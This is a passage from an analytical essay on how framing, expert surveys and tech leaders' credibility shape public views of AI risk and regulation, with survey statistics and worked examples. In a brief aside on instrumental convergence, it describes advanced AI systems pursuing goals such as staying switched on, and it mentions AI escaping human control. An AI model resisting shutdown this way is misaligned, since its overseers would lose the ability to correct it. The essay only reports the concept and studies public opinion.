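The abstract reports that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points (P = 0.069), and the 95% interval for the change runs from about −9.8 to 1.4. Support rose by 5.4 points after the negative text. This rise passes the usual 0.05 threshold (P = 0.027), but only because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which doesn't count chance results in the opposite direction. A two-sided test gives P = 0.053.

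The difference between the two texts is much more certain. Support for regulation was nearly ten points higher among people who read the negative text than among those who read the positive one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand experiments. So what people read affected their views on regulation. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the good news and how much from the bad.

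Beliefs about the environment shifted about five times as much as support for regulation, in both directions. If the texts influenced policy views only through those beliefs, a one-point change in belief changed support by about a fifth of a point.

The positive text had its largest policy effect on subsidies, according to Brodeur and colleagues because it was about buildings and the subsidies were for heating and cooling them. The regulation question was about AI companies, which the text hardly discussed. The negative text discussed AI in general, which may be why it also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The two texts were too different to show that bad news affects other beliefs more easily than good news does.

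People who read any of the texts felt less informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing, by about four to five points on a scale from 0 to 100. Perhaps reading a few figures made them realize how little they had known.

The experiment covered only environmental rules. A promise of lower heating bills might not change support for safety tests, because it gives no reason to think AI systems are safe.

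### How people weigh risk against benefit

People weigh AI's benefits against its risks, so a message about benefits can change their overall opinion of AI without mentioning risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) measured how people weigh the two. The study asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to imagine things AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars, running companies or destroying humanity. Each person rated 15 of 71 such scenarios for risk, benefit and value, meaning how positive or negative the scenario would be overall.

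The results roughly fit a simple formula:

value = benefit − w × risk,

where w is the number of points of benefit needed to make up for one point of risk. It is about one half for the public and one third for the experts. Both groups give benefits more weight than risks, and the experts discount risks more heavily.

The public and experts can agree on how risky and beneficial an AI system is but disagree about whether it is good overall, because the public gives risk more weight. Suppose both rate a system that screens job applicants at 25 for benefit and 60 for risk, on scales from −100 to 100. The public subtracts half the risk rating from the benefit rating, which gives 25 − 60/2 = −5, so they would rather not have the system. Experts subtract a third of the risk rating, which gives 25 − 60/3 = +5, so they would rather have it.

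The formula is a simplification, however, and here it matters. These are the full equations that Brauner and colleagues estimated, with the constants converted to points:

public: value = 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk − 3.6

experts: value = 0.623 × benefit − 0.195 × risk − 10.1

The constant at the end is the verdict on a development with neutral ratings for both risk and benefit, and the experts' constant is lower. With the constants included, the screening system scores −7.7 with the public and −6.2 with the experts, so both groups reject it. The groups can still disagree about a system that is both riskier and more useful. If it is rated 90 for risk and 48 for benefit, the public's verdict is −2.3 and the experts' is +2.3, which is a small difference.

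On average, the experts gave the scenarios a value of −4.0 and the public gave them −19.7. The experts were more favourable because they saw less risk (19, against the public's 35) and more benefit (15, against −5). For AI deciding on medical treatments, for instance, experts rated the benefit at 55 and the public rated it at 6. Almost none of the gap in value comes from how the two groups weigh risk. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's own value.

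For communicators, this suggests that disagreement about AI has more to do with what people expect from it than with how cautious they are. It also suggests that messages about benefits could strongly affect opinion. In the equation for the public, ten extra points of perceived benefit raise the verdict by seven points, while ten fewer points of perceived risk raise it by less than four. People who saw more benefit also tended to see less risk (a correlation of −0.64). Brauner and colleagues think that people may adjust one judgement to fit the other, to avoid believing that something is both very useful and very dangerous. If so, a message about benefits could also lower perceived risk.

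None of this comes from an experiment. Participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, and asking whether something is "useful" is close to asking whether it is "positive". Both may inflate the weight on benefits. The risks article had the larger effect in the Georgia State results, but this can be consistent with a larger weight on benefits. An article's effect depends on both the weights and how far the article moves each rating, and a frightening article can make AI seem less useful as well as more dangerous.

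### When one message gives both sides

The effects of a message that explains both risks and benefits cancel only if the two sides are equally persuasive, and giving them equal length doesn't guarantee that. Neither the Georgia State experiment nor Brodeur's gave anyone both messages. If the effects of the two Georgia State articles simply added up, someone who read both would rate AI's impact 0.4 points lower than someone who read neither. On the same assumption, Brodeur's two texts together would lower the rating of AI's effect on the environment by about nine points but raise support for regulation by only about one.

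Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, using a March 2020 survey of 1,936 US adults. One group read that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group read that it brings many dangers and could end humanity. A third read both statements in random order, and a fourth read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

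| What people read | Support for AI |
|---|---|
| Benefits only | 2.59 |
| Benefits and dangers | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Dangers only | 2.41 |

People who read both sentences scored close to people who read neither, as they would if the effects cancelled. But only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant. With about 470 people per group, the margin of error on the gap between "both" and "neither" is about 0.11 points, which is larger than the gap itself. A single sentence had so little effect that there was little to cancel. Bingaman and colleagues say they failed to show that competing frames neutralise each other.

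Images of film villains such as the Terminator had no effect by themselves, and neither did images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. But support was lowest, at 2.22, when the villains appeared with the sentence about dangers, and highest, at 2.70, when the voice assistants appeared with the one about benefits. A picture of a killer robot may therefore keep a balanced article from having a balanced effect.

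A polling firm tried something similar with an actual policy in April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some AI development. It asked one group of Americans the question alone, told a second group that some people supported the pause, and told a third that some supported it and others opposed it. Support was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively. Mentioning the opposition made almost no difference, although a campaign would make a much stronger argument than a line in a survey question.

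Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) also used a two-sided design in *Artists or art thieves?*, a study of the narrower dispute over AI image generators. They showed Americans tweets that called the output real art, voiced artists' objections, or offered competing interpretations. This dispute has little to do with safety, so the study is a poor guide to how people would respond to a warning that also mentioned cures for disease.

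These experiments on support for AI don't show whether people trust a two-sided message more. A speaker who admits the other side's best point may seem more honest, and listeners who later hear that point elsewhere may be less likely to feel misled. But the admission may also give doubters a reason they had not thought of. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants how much they trust the speaker as well as what they think of AI. Researchers have already measured trust this way with messages that admit a vaccine's drawbacks.

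People seem to support AI safety rules even when the benefits of AI are explained too. Lundgren and Tallberg had participants in seven countries read about both the benefits and the risks, at similar length, before comparing proposals for regulation. The text on the workplace, for example, covered productivity and economic growth as well as the risks. Participants still tended to choose proposals aimed at safety over those aimed at innovation. Because everyone read the balanced text, the experiment cannot show whether support would have been higher without it.

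### A correction or a sales pitch

If a message about benefits lowers support for regulation, as Brodeur's positive text may have done, someone who fears overregulation could call that a useful correction. If the public is too gloomy, accurate good news should make people less willing to accept rules that delay the benefits, just as accurate bad news should make them more willing. Such a message also shows people what they might lose through regulation, which polls seldom do.

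Someone who fears underregulation could call the same message lobbying. AI companies profit from lighter rules and can afford to repeat the good news far more often than anyone can reply. Their claims can be true and still mislead by changing the subject, as the positive text in the electricity experiment did. The rules would have covered environmental damage done by AI companies, but the text discussed savings in buildings and didn't mention how much power AI itself consumes. A reader could therefore turn against the rules without learning anything about the damage they were meant to limit. The text's most impressive figures also depended on efficiency policies and clean power, so readers could easily credit AI with what governments would have to do.

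The negative text invites a similar complaint, since its comparison with Ireland assumed AI in every Google search.

The size of a treatment effect doesn't show whether a message informed people or misled them by omission. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the message is accurate, whether it is relevant to the rule in question, and whether its effect lasts after people hear a reply. They could give everyone the positive text and then tell a random half how much electricity AI uses. If support for the rules returned to the control group's level, the text would have worked mainly by leaving something out. If support stayed down, people would have considered the electricity use and still preferred lighter rules. Researchers could test a warning the same way, with a reply about the medical treatments or products that regulation might delay.

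## What the concern of experts adds

Few people can judge for themselves whether a future AI system might escape human control, so warnings often rely on what experts believe. A campaigner might say that AI researchers fear a catastrophe, a company might reply that most of them expect AI to do good, and surveys support both claims.

### Optimists who see a serious danger

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts. The experts were drawn from people who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered between August and October 2024.

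| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

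The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole, but roughly as worried about false information, bias and weak regulation. One expert at a nonprofit told interviewers that rules should be limited so that the US could compete, but that having no guardrails would be "wild". McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 21% of the experts were unsure whether government would do too much or too little to regulate AI. That leaves fewer than a quarter who were more worried that it would do too much.

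The average expert view also depends on who is in the sample. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to benefit the country. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. Pew could not weight the answers to match the make-up of the profession because nobody knows what it is.

A second group of experts sounds much more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used three rounds of the Delphi method to question 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. In this method, experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists panel members from universities, governments,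 AI safety institutes and large companies.

The experts rated up to 24 risks, leaving out any they did not know about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

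| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

These figures are easy to misquote. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Nor can the risks be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

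1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But one disaster could count under several headings, such as a cyberattack by an AI with dangerous capabilities. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall chance.

The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. Its members specialise in AI risks, some volunteered, and each rated the dangers closest to their own work. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

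The optimism in Pew's survey is consistent with the odds in the Delphi study. Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 75% chance of making the country richer and healthier, a 15% chance of changing little and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. She would tell Pew that AI's likely effect is positive, and tell the Delphi researchers that the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

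The odds experts give vary enormously with the outcome they are asked about. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, about two outcomes of very different severity. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked about an even worse one.

| Outcome | Deadline | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
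| AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity, slow AI progress | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| The same catastrophe, rapid AI progress | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none given | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |

The public's median estimate of the chance of the 50-death event was 35%, compared with the experts' 62%. So the public is gloomier than experts about AI in general but thinks a major accident or attack is less likely. Some of the public's gloom is about other matters. In Pew's survey, 57% of the public but 37% of the experts were highly concerned that AI would weaken human connection.

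The figures in the table's last row come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that put the same question to an audience at Harvard University. The mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high odds. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

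Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey and argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that researchers answered questions with four different wordings, and that the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This shows that small changes in wording make little difference to the answer, but it doesn't address Dietterich's objection, because all four versions mentioned extinction or something close to it.

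Wording can greatly affect the answers to such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for advanced AI differed by more than 69 years between two descriptions of what machines would be able to do.

An open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". But like a poll about the country's biggest problem, a question about the biggest worry can miss other concerns. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still mention disinformation first.

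Researchers' views on the speed of development also seem divided. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers in which four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may have moved, but the two results do not measure a trend because opposing maximum speed is different from favouring a slowdown.

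### How experts gave AI risk its public image

Most people have never read a survey of AI researchers. They know the views of a few experts who appear in the news, and those experts may have strongly influenced what people think of when they hear "AI risk."

Neri and Cozman (2020) studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*. They applied the theory of social amplification of risk, which holds that journalists, scientists and campaigners can strengthen or weaken a signal of danger before it reaches the public. For nuclear power, that signal was often an accident, but Neri and Cozman found that AI became associated with risk, mostly existential risk, mainly through experts' public statements. The association became popular from the last quarter of 2014.

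In those months the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, neither of them an AI researcher, warned publicly about AI. People outside a field may give more weight to a famous physicist than to a specialist they have never heard of. The image that spread on Twitter could therefore differ from what most researchers worried about, and the London survey suggests that it did.

Twitter users did not represent the general public, and their posts show what they discussed rather than what they believed. The warnings also were not assigned at random. Still, an AI accident is unlikely to explain the timing, since none of comparable prominence occurred then.

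### The gateway belief model

Experts might persuade people by their numbers as well as their fame. Psychologists who study climate communication developed the gateway belief model to explain how. It starts from perceived consensus, the share of experts whom a person believes to agree on a point, and describes a sequence:

1. A message says that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change.
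2. A shopkeeper who had thought the figure was about 65% now puts it at 80%.
3. Because more experts agree than he had thought, he becomes surer that climate change is real and human-caused, and more worried about it.
4. Being surer and more worried, he gives more support to action against it.

Perceived consensus is called the "gateway" because changes in it lead to the other changes. In the model, it affects policy views only through beliefs and worry. The model therefore adds steps to the chain from perceived risk to support for regulation, and an effect can weaken at each step.

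Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, an experiment with 1,104 US adults. People who saw the 97% figure raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Their beliefs, worry and support for action changed much less, and the researchers used a statistical model to link these changes to the new estimate.

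The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and objected that people who had seen the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. On this reading, the experiment showed that people can repeat a number they have just read, and the evidence for the rest of the sequence was correlational. In 2019, van der Linden and two of the original researchers published a larger experiment with 6,301 Americans and reported that its results supported the model.

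*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 10,527 people that still left the last step in doubt. The table gives the effects of the standard message in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the belief | 0.01 to 0.15 across beliefs |
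| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | no direct effect found | |

An effect of 0.47 would move someone from the middle of the control group to above 68% of it, while an effect of 0.05 would move them to above only 52%. The message's effect on worry was therefore much smaller than its initial effect.

The missing effect on policy support does not refute the model, though, because the model predicts an effect too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Suppose the message raises worry by 0.05 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry raises policy support by 0.49, the figure that linked perceived risk to support for slowing AI in the AIMS survey. Support would then rise by 0.05 × 0.49, or about 0.025 standard deviations, which is about one percentage point if half the public supports the policy. An experiment would need about 25,000 people per group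 for a good chance of detecting that effect. Većkalov and colleagues had roughly 3,500 per group, if their three groups were equal, so their experiment could not reliably distinguish it from zero.

The third group in that experiment is especially relevant to AI. Its message added that scientists agree that climate change is a crisis, which is closer to a warning than to a statement of fact. The addition made no difference, perhaps because people who accept that climate change is happening already assume that scientists find it serious.

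Both messages worked better on people who had not seen them before and had underestimated how much scientists agree, including people on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists. This is somewhat encouraging for people communicating about AI, since surveys of AI researchers are much less familiar than the 97% figure.

### A consensus message about AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that applied the gateway model to AI with an optimistic message. Telling people about scientific agreement on socially good AI raised perceived consensus. Higher perceived consensus was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it.

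The route varied with people's confidence that scientists can work together effectively, which the researchers call collective scientific efficacy. The path through beliefs was stronger when this confidence was low, and the path through hope was stronger when it was high. People may need some confidence in scientists before scientists' agreement gives them hope.

These experiments show that people's beliefs about what AI experts think can change and may be connected to the policies they want. They do not show that expert agreement about danger would raise support for regulation, because they tested a message of good news, the hope it produced, and support for more research. A warning would have to work through worry, which barely changed in the 27-country test. The effects on support were also indirect, so confounding could explain part of them.

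Zhang and Menon's experiment on automation doesn't settle what experts' concern adds either, because its participants learned when experts expected powerful AI, but not how many experts agreed or whether they were worried.

Anyone writing a consensus message about AI risk also has to identify a claim that experts agree on. The climate message uses a finding about the present that nearly all specialists accept. The closest equivalent for AI may be that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a clear majority, but the sample is small, the claim is modest, and the result does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

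The choice of words could steer how an audience reads the median of 5% for extinction. Because a median splits the answers in half, a campaigner can accurately say that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, and a company can just as accurately say that half of them put it at 5% or less.

An accurate message about experts' views could even reduce worry, because readers who had thought experts were terrified would learn that most expect AI to do good. It could also worry readers who had not realized that many experts see a serious danger. Suppose readers are told that four in ten researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Someone who had guessed one in ten should become more worried, and someone who had guessed eight in ten should become less so. If the audience contained equal numbers of each, average worry might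 not change, even though everyone had learned something.

Some readers would find the researchers' estimates reassuring because their own are higher. Before the Harvard event, audience members put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, three times the researchers' 2023 mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap to a combination of who chose to attend, differences in the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

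Open letters avoid some of these problems by asking experts to sign a single text. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. But a letter only shows how many people signed, while perceived consensus is the share of experts who readers think agree. A reader who doesn't know how many people work at these companies can't tell whether 1,171 is most of them or a small minority. Signing also doesn't mean agreeing with the whole text. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of early signatories of that year's letter calling for a pause, found that even the first few hundred did not endorse every line.

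### When the experts disagree in public

Television debates about AI often pair an expert who fears catastrophe with one who finds the idea absurd. Research on other subjects suggests that this format can hide agreement among experts. Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between claims that nearly all the economists accepted and claims that split them, even though they had the same numbers as the other participants.

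Disagreement among experts can also weaken support for policy. In a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy. This helps explain why industries facing regulation have sometimes chosen to cast doubt on the science.

Disagreement among experts could do less damage in AI than in those cases, because AI experts mostly disagree about how likely harm is. A scientist who denies human-caused climate change is saying that the problem does not exist, so a listener who believes him has no reason to act. But if half the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it might collapse, few drivers would wait for the other half to agree before avoiding it. Listeners who think about AI this way could treat the experts' disagreement as itself a reason for safety tests. Others might conclude that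 nobody knows anything and stop listening.

The survey of 111 experts found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Many respondents did not know the arguments about risk in detail. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems will pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. Someone worried about catastrophe could take this as evidence that the sceptics have not considered the case for concern, while a sceptic could reply that working researchers have not found the concept useful.

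Experts who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree about which danger matters most. When Saeri and colleagues asked their whole panel to pick three top concerns from the 24 risks, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%. An average of expert opinion can also describe a view that hardly any expert holds. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 experts how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI will have spread by 2035. Forty-six per cent expected it to stay with a few actors and 54% expected dozens to have it, with few in between.

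The experts in the Delphi study agreed that "pragmatic" measures would reduce the expected severity of all 24 risks, a finding that communicators seldom use. They thought these measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from about 21% to 12%. A message giving both figures would report the experts' worry and their belief that something can be done. In health research, fear appeals were more effective when they included this kind of efficacy information. However, Saeri and colleagues did not define "pragmatic" measures, so each expert may have had different policies in mind. The result lends no particular support to licensing, a slowdown or any other specific rule.

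### What listeners object to

Many people already accept experts' warnings without hearing how many experts agree. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 US adults on the previous month's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed.

Rethink Priorities also sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common, in a little over a third of cases, was that other problems were more important. Only about a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

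A consensus message is aimed at the second group, whose members might reconsider if they knew that many researchers took the danger seriously. It is less relevant to the first group, because someone who ranks climate change, poverty or war above AI can believe every expert on AI and still keep that ranking. AI researchers have no special authority on how AI compares with other problems.

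## Technology company leaders as messengers

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, whose warnings about AI get much of the news coverage. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, reports that 74% of US adults had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development.

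People can distrust a speaker without dismissing what he says, so such warnings may still affect people who distrust AI leaders. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from the same month, in which only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 48% of Americans (the 74% who distrust the leaders minus the 26%) distrust them but don't call their warnings a stunt. Some of this group may be undecided, and others may think the leaders honestly fear the technology but can't be trusted to manage it.

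### What people distrust them to do

Distrust of technology executives was already common in 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported in August that 82% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In a November 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, a smaller share than for any other group Pew asked about (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). These polls measured different things, so they don't show whether trust has risen or fallen.

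Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) quotes the head of the polling firm Generation Lab, who said the experts it surveyed were worried about the intentions of the men in charge. Yet 72% of the experts were at least somewhat optimistic about how AI would turn out.

Young adults have little trust in individual AI executives. In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir, 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei.

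Amodei has warned about catastrophe far more than Zuckerberg has, but the warnings don't seem to have made young people trust him much. They may not have lowered trust in him either, since many respondents probably knew little about him and may have chosen "don't trust" by default.

All these questions concern how leaders will behave or whether people trust them in general, not whether people believe a particular statement. A smoker might not trust a tobacco executive to write health policy but would probably believe him if he said cigarettes cause cancer.

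### Expertise, trustworthiness and interest

Source credibility consists of how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. A mechanic who tells a driver to replace her brakes knows more about brakes than she does, but he earns money from the repair. If he tells her they will last another year, she has more reason to believe him, because he is turning down work.

The mechanic's second remark is a statement against interest, which persuades because it rules out the most obvious dishonest motive. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded readers when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, which would hurt people like him, but had little success when he argued for giving them less.

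A chief executive who says that his product might kill everyone is speaking to both customers and investors. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that describing AI as dangerous frightens consumers but helps with fundraising, because it suggests that only a few companies can build it safely. Listeners who think about customers will find the warning more credible because it seems to hurt the company, while those who think about investors will hear a sales pitch.

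### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the effect of a warning on a listener's belief depends on the motive they assume the speaker has. In an example with invented numbers, Maria and Tom both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger, then hear a company leader say that it does.

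Maria thinks leaders warn only if the danger is real. Taken literally, that would make her certain after one warning. Suppose instead that she starts out 20% sure the danger is real and allows for some false alarms, expecting leaders to warn 60% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. In 100 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 20, and leaders would warn in 12 of them. They would also warn in 8 of the other 80. Of the 20 warnings, 12 would be right, so a warning should raise Maria's belief from 20% to 60%.

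Tom thinks leaders warn to advertise their product, so he expects a warning 60% of the time whether or not the danger is real. Leaders would then warn in 12 of the 20 dangerous situations and 48 of the 80 safe ones. Since 12 of those 60 warnings would be right, hearing a warning leaves his belief that the danger is real at 20%.

In general,

belief after a warning = (0.2 × r) / (0.2 × r + 0.8 × f),

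where r is the chance that leaders warn if the danger is real and f is the chance that they warn if it isn't.

| What the listener thinks leaders do | r | f | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only if the danger is real | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Warn mostly if the danger is real (Maria) | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Warn to advertise, whatever the danger (Tom) | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Hide real dangers and advertise imaginary ones | 20% | 40% | 11% |

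Tom's suspicion makes the warning worthless to him as evidence, but it gives him no reason to think AI is safer than he previously thought. He could conclude that AI is harmless because its makers call it dangerous only if he held the view in the last row, that leaders are more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear. That view could be true, since a company with a truly dangerous product might keep quiet to avoid regulation, but it is a much stronger claim than that leaders like publicity.

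A second leader's warning adds evidence only if it is partly independent of the first. If Maria thinks the two leaders reached their views separately, her confidence rises from 60% to 90% after the second warning. It should stay close to 60% if she thinks the second leader is copying a strategy that worked for the first.

Reassurance needs the same scrutiny. Someone who sells AI has an obvious reason to call it safe, and a listener who expects that claim regardless of the facts should learn nothing from it.

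### Advertising, or rules that hurt smaller rivals

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI work as advertising. In his account, investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful. A warning that AI could end civilisation supports that belief and implies that AI can also handle routine tasks such as answering emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public when Serazio wrote, so investors' belief in AI's power was worth a great deal of money.

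Serazio thinks a leader can be alarmed and advertising at the same time, and doesn't say that the warnings are false. Serazio also calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". This makes the claim hard to test, because evidence that a leader was sincere would not refute it.

Other critics suspect that companies talk about danger to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who long worked at Meta, has accused AI executives of spreading fear to win over regulators, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made similar arguments. Suppose a law requires a $20 million safety audit. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $15 million in the bank would have to close or sell itself to the larger company.

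Many technology executives play down the risk of extinction from AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg opposed the coordinated slowdown that Amodei and Altman supported in September. This could count against the claim that talk of extinction is good for business, since more executives would engage in it if it were. But a company whose main product is a powerful AI model may gain more from frightening claims about such models than one that earns its money from advertising or online shopping.

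The timing of Altman's statements also gives some reason to doubt that fear is a sales technique. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He sounded much more cheerful in 2023 and 2024, when the company had a product to sell. A sceptic could explain the same timing by saying that fear helped the young organisation attract money and staff, and that it no longer needed that help once ChatGPT had succeeded.

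Warnings may also drive customers away. In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) blames the industry's poor reputation partly on its own fearmongering. If that is right, the warnings hurt the leaders' own companies, which makes them more credible. However, the article offers no evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from that of job losses, data centers or people's experiences with chatbots.

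In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements on developers of the most expensive models. Their opposition counts against the simplest version of the argument that executives warn about AI risks to bring in regulation that drives out smaller rivals. The bill would have been a poor way to do that, since it would not have applied to most small firms. But the opposition fits another criticism, that executives want credit for concern without accepting limits.

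Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how hard it is for company leaders to sound believable. When they say that today's AI will transform people's lives, many listeners compare this with their own experience and don't see why it is such a big deal. Listeners who hear them warn that future AI could be catastrophic ask why they are racing to build it. Axios adds that the leading companies work with unreleased models, which gives their leaders a reason for alarm that the public cannot check.

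A leader can reduce some of this suspicion by doing something that a company interested only in publicity would avoid. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators monitor their safety practices from inside, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Evaluators with that much access could embarrass a careless company, so the arrangement should persuade suspicious listeners more than another speech would. Until the evaluators start work, though, the companies have only made a promise, which takes little effort.

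### Chief executives and employees who resign

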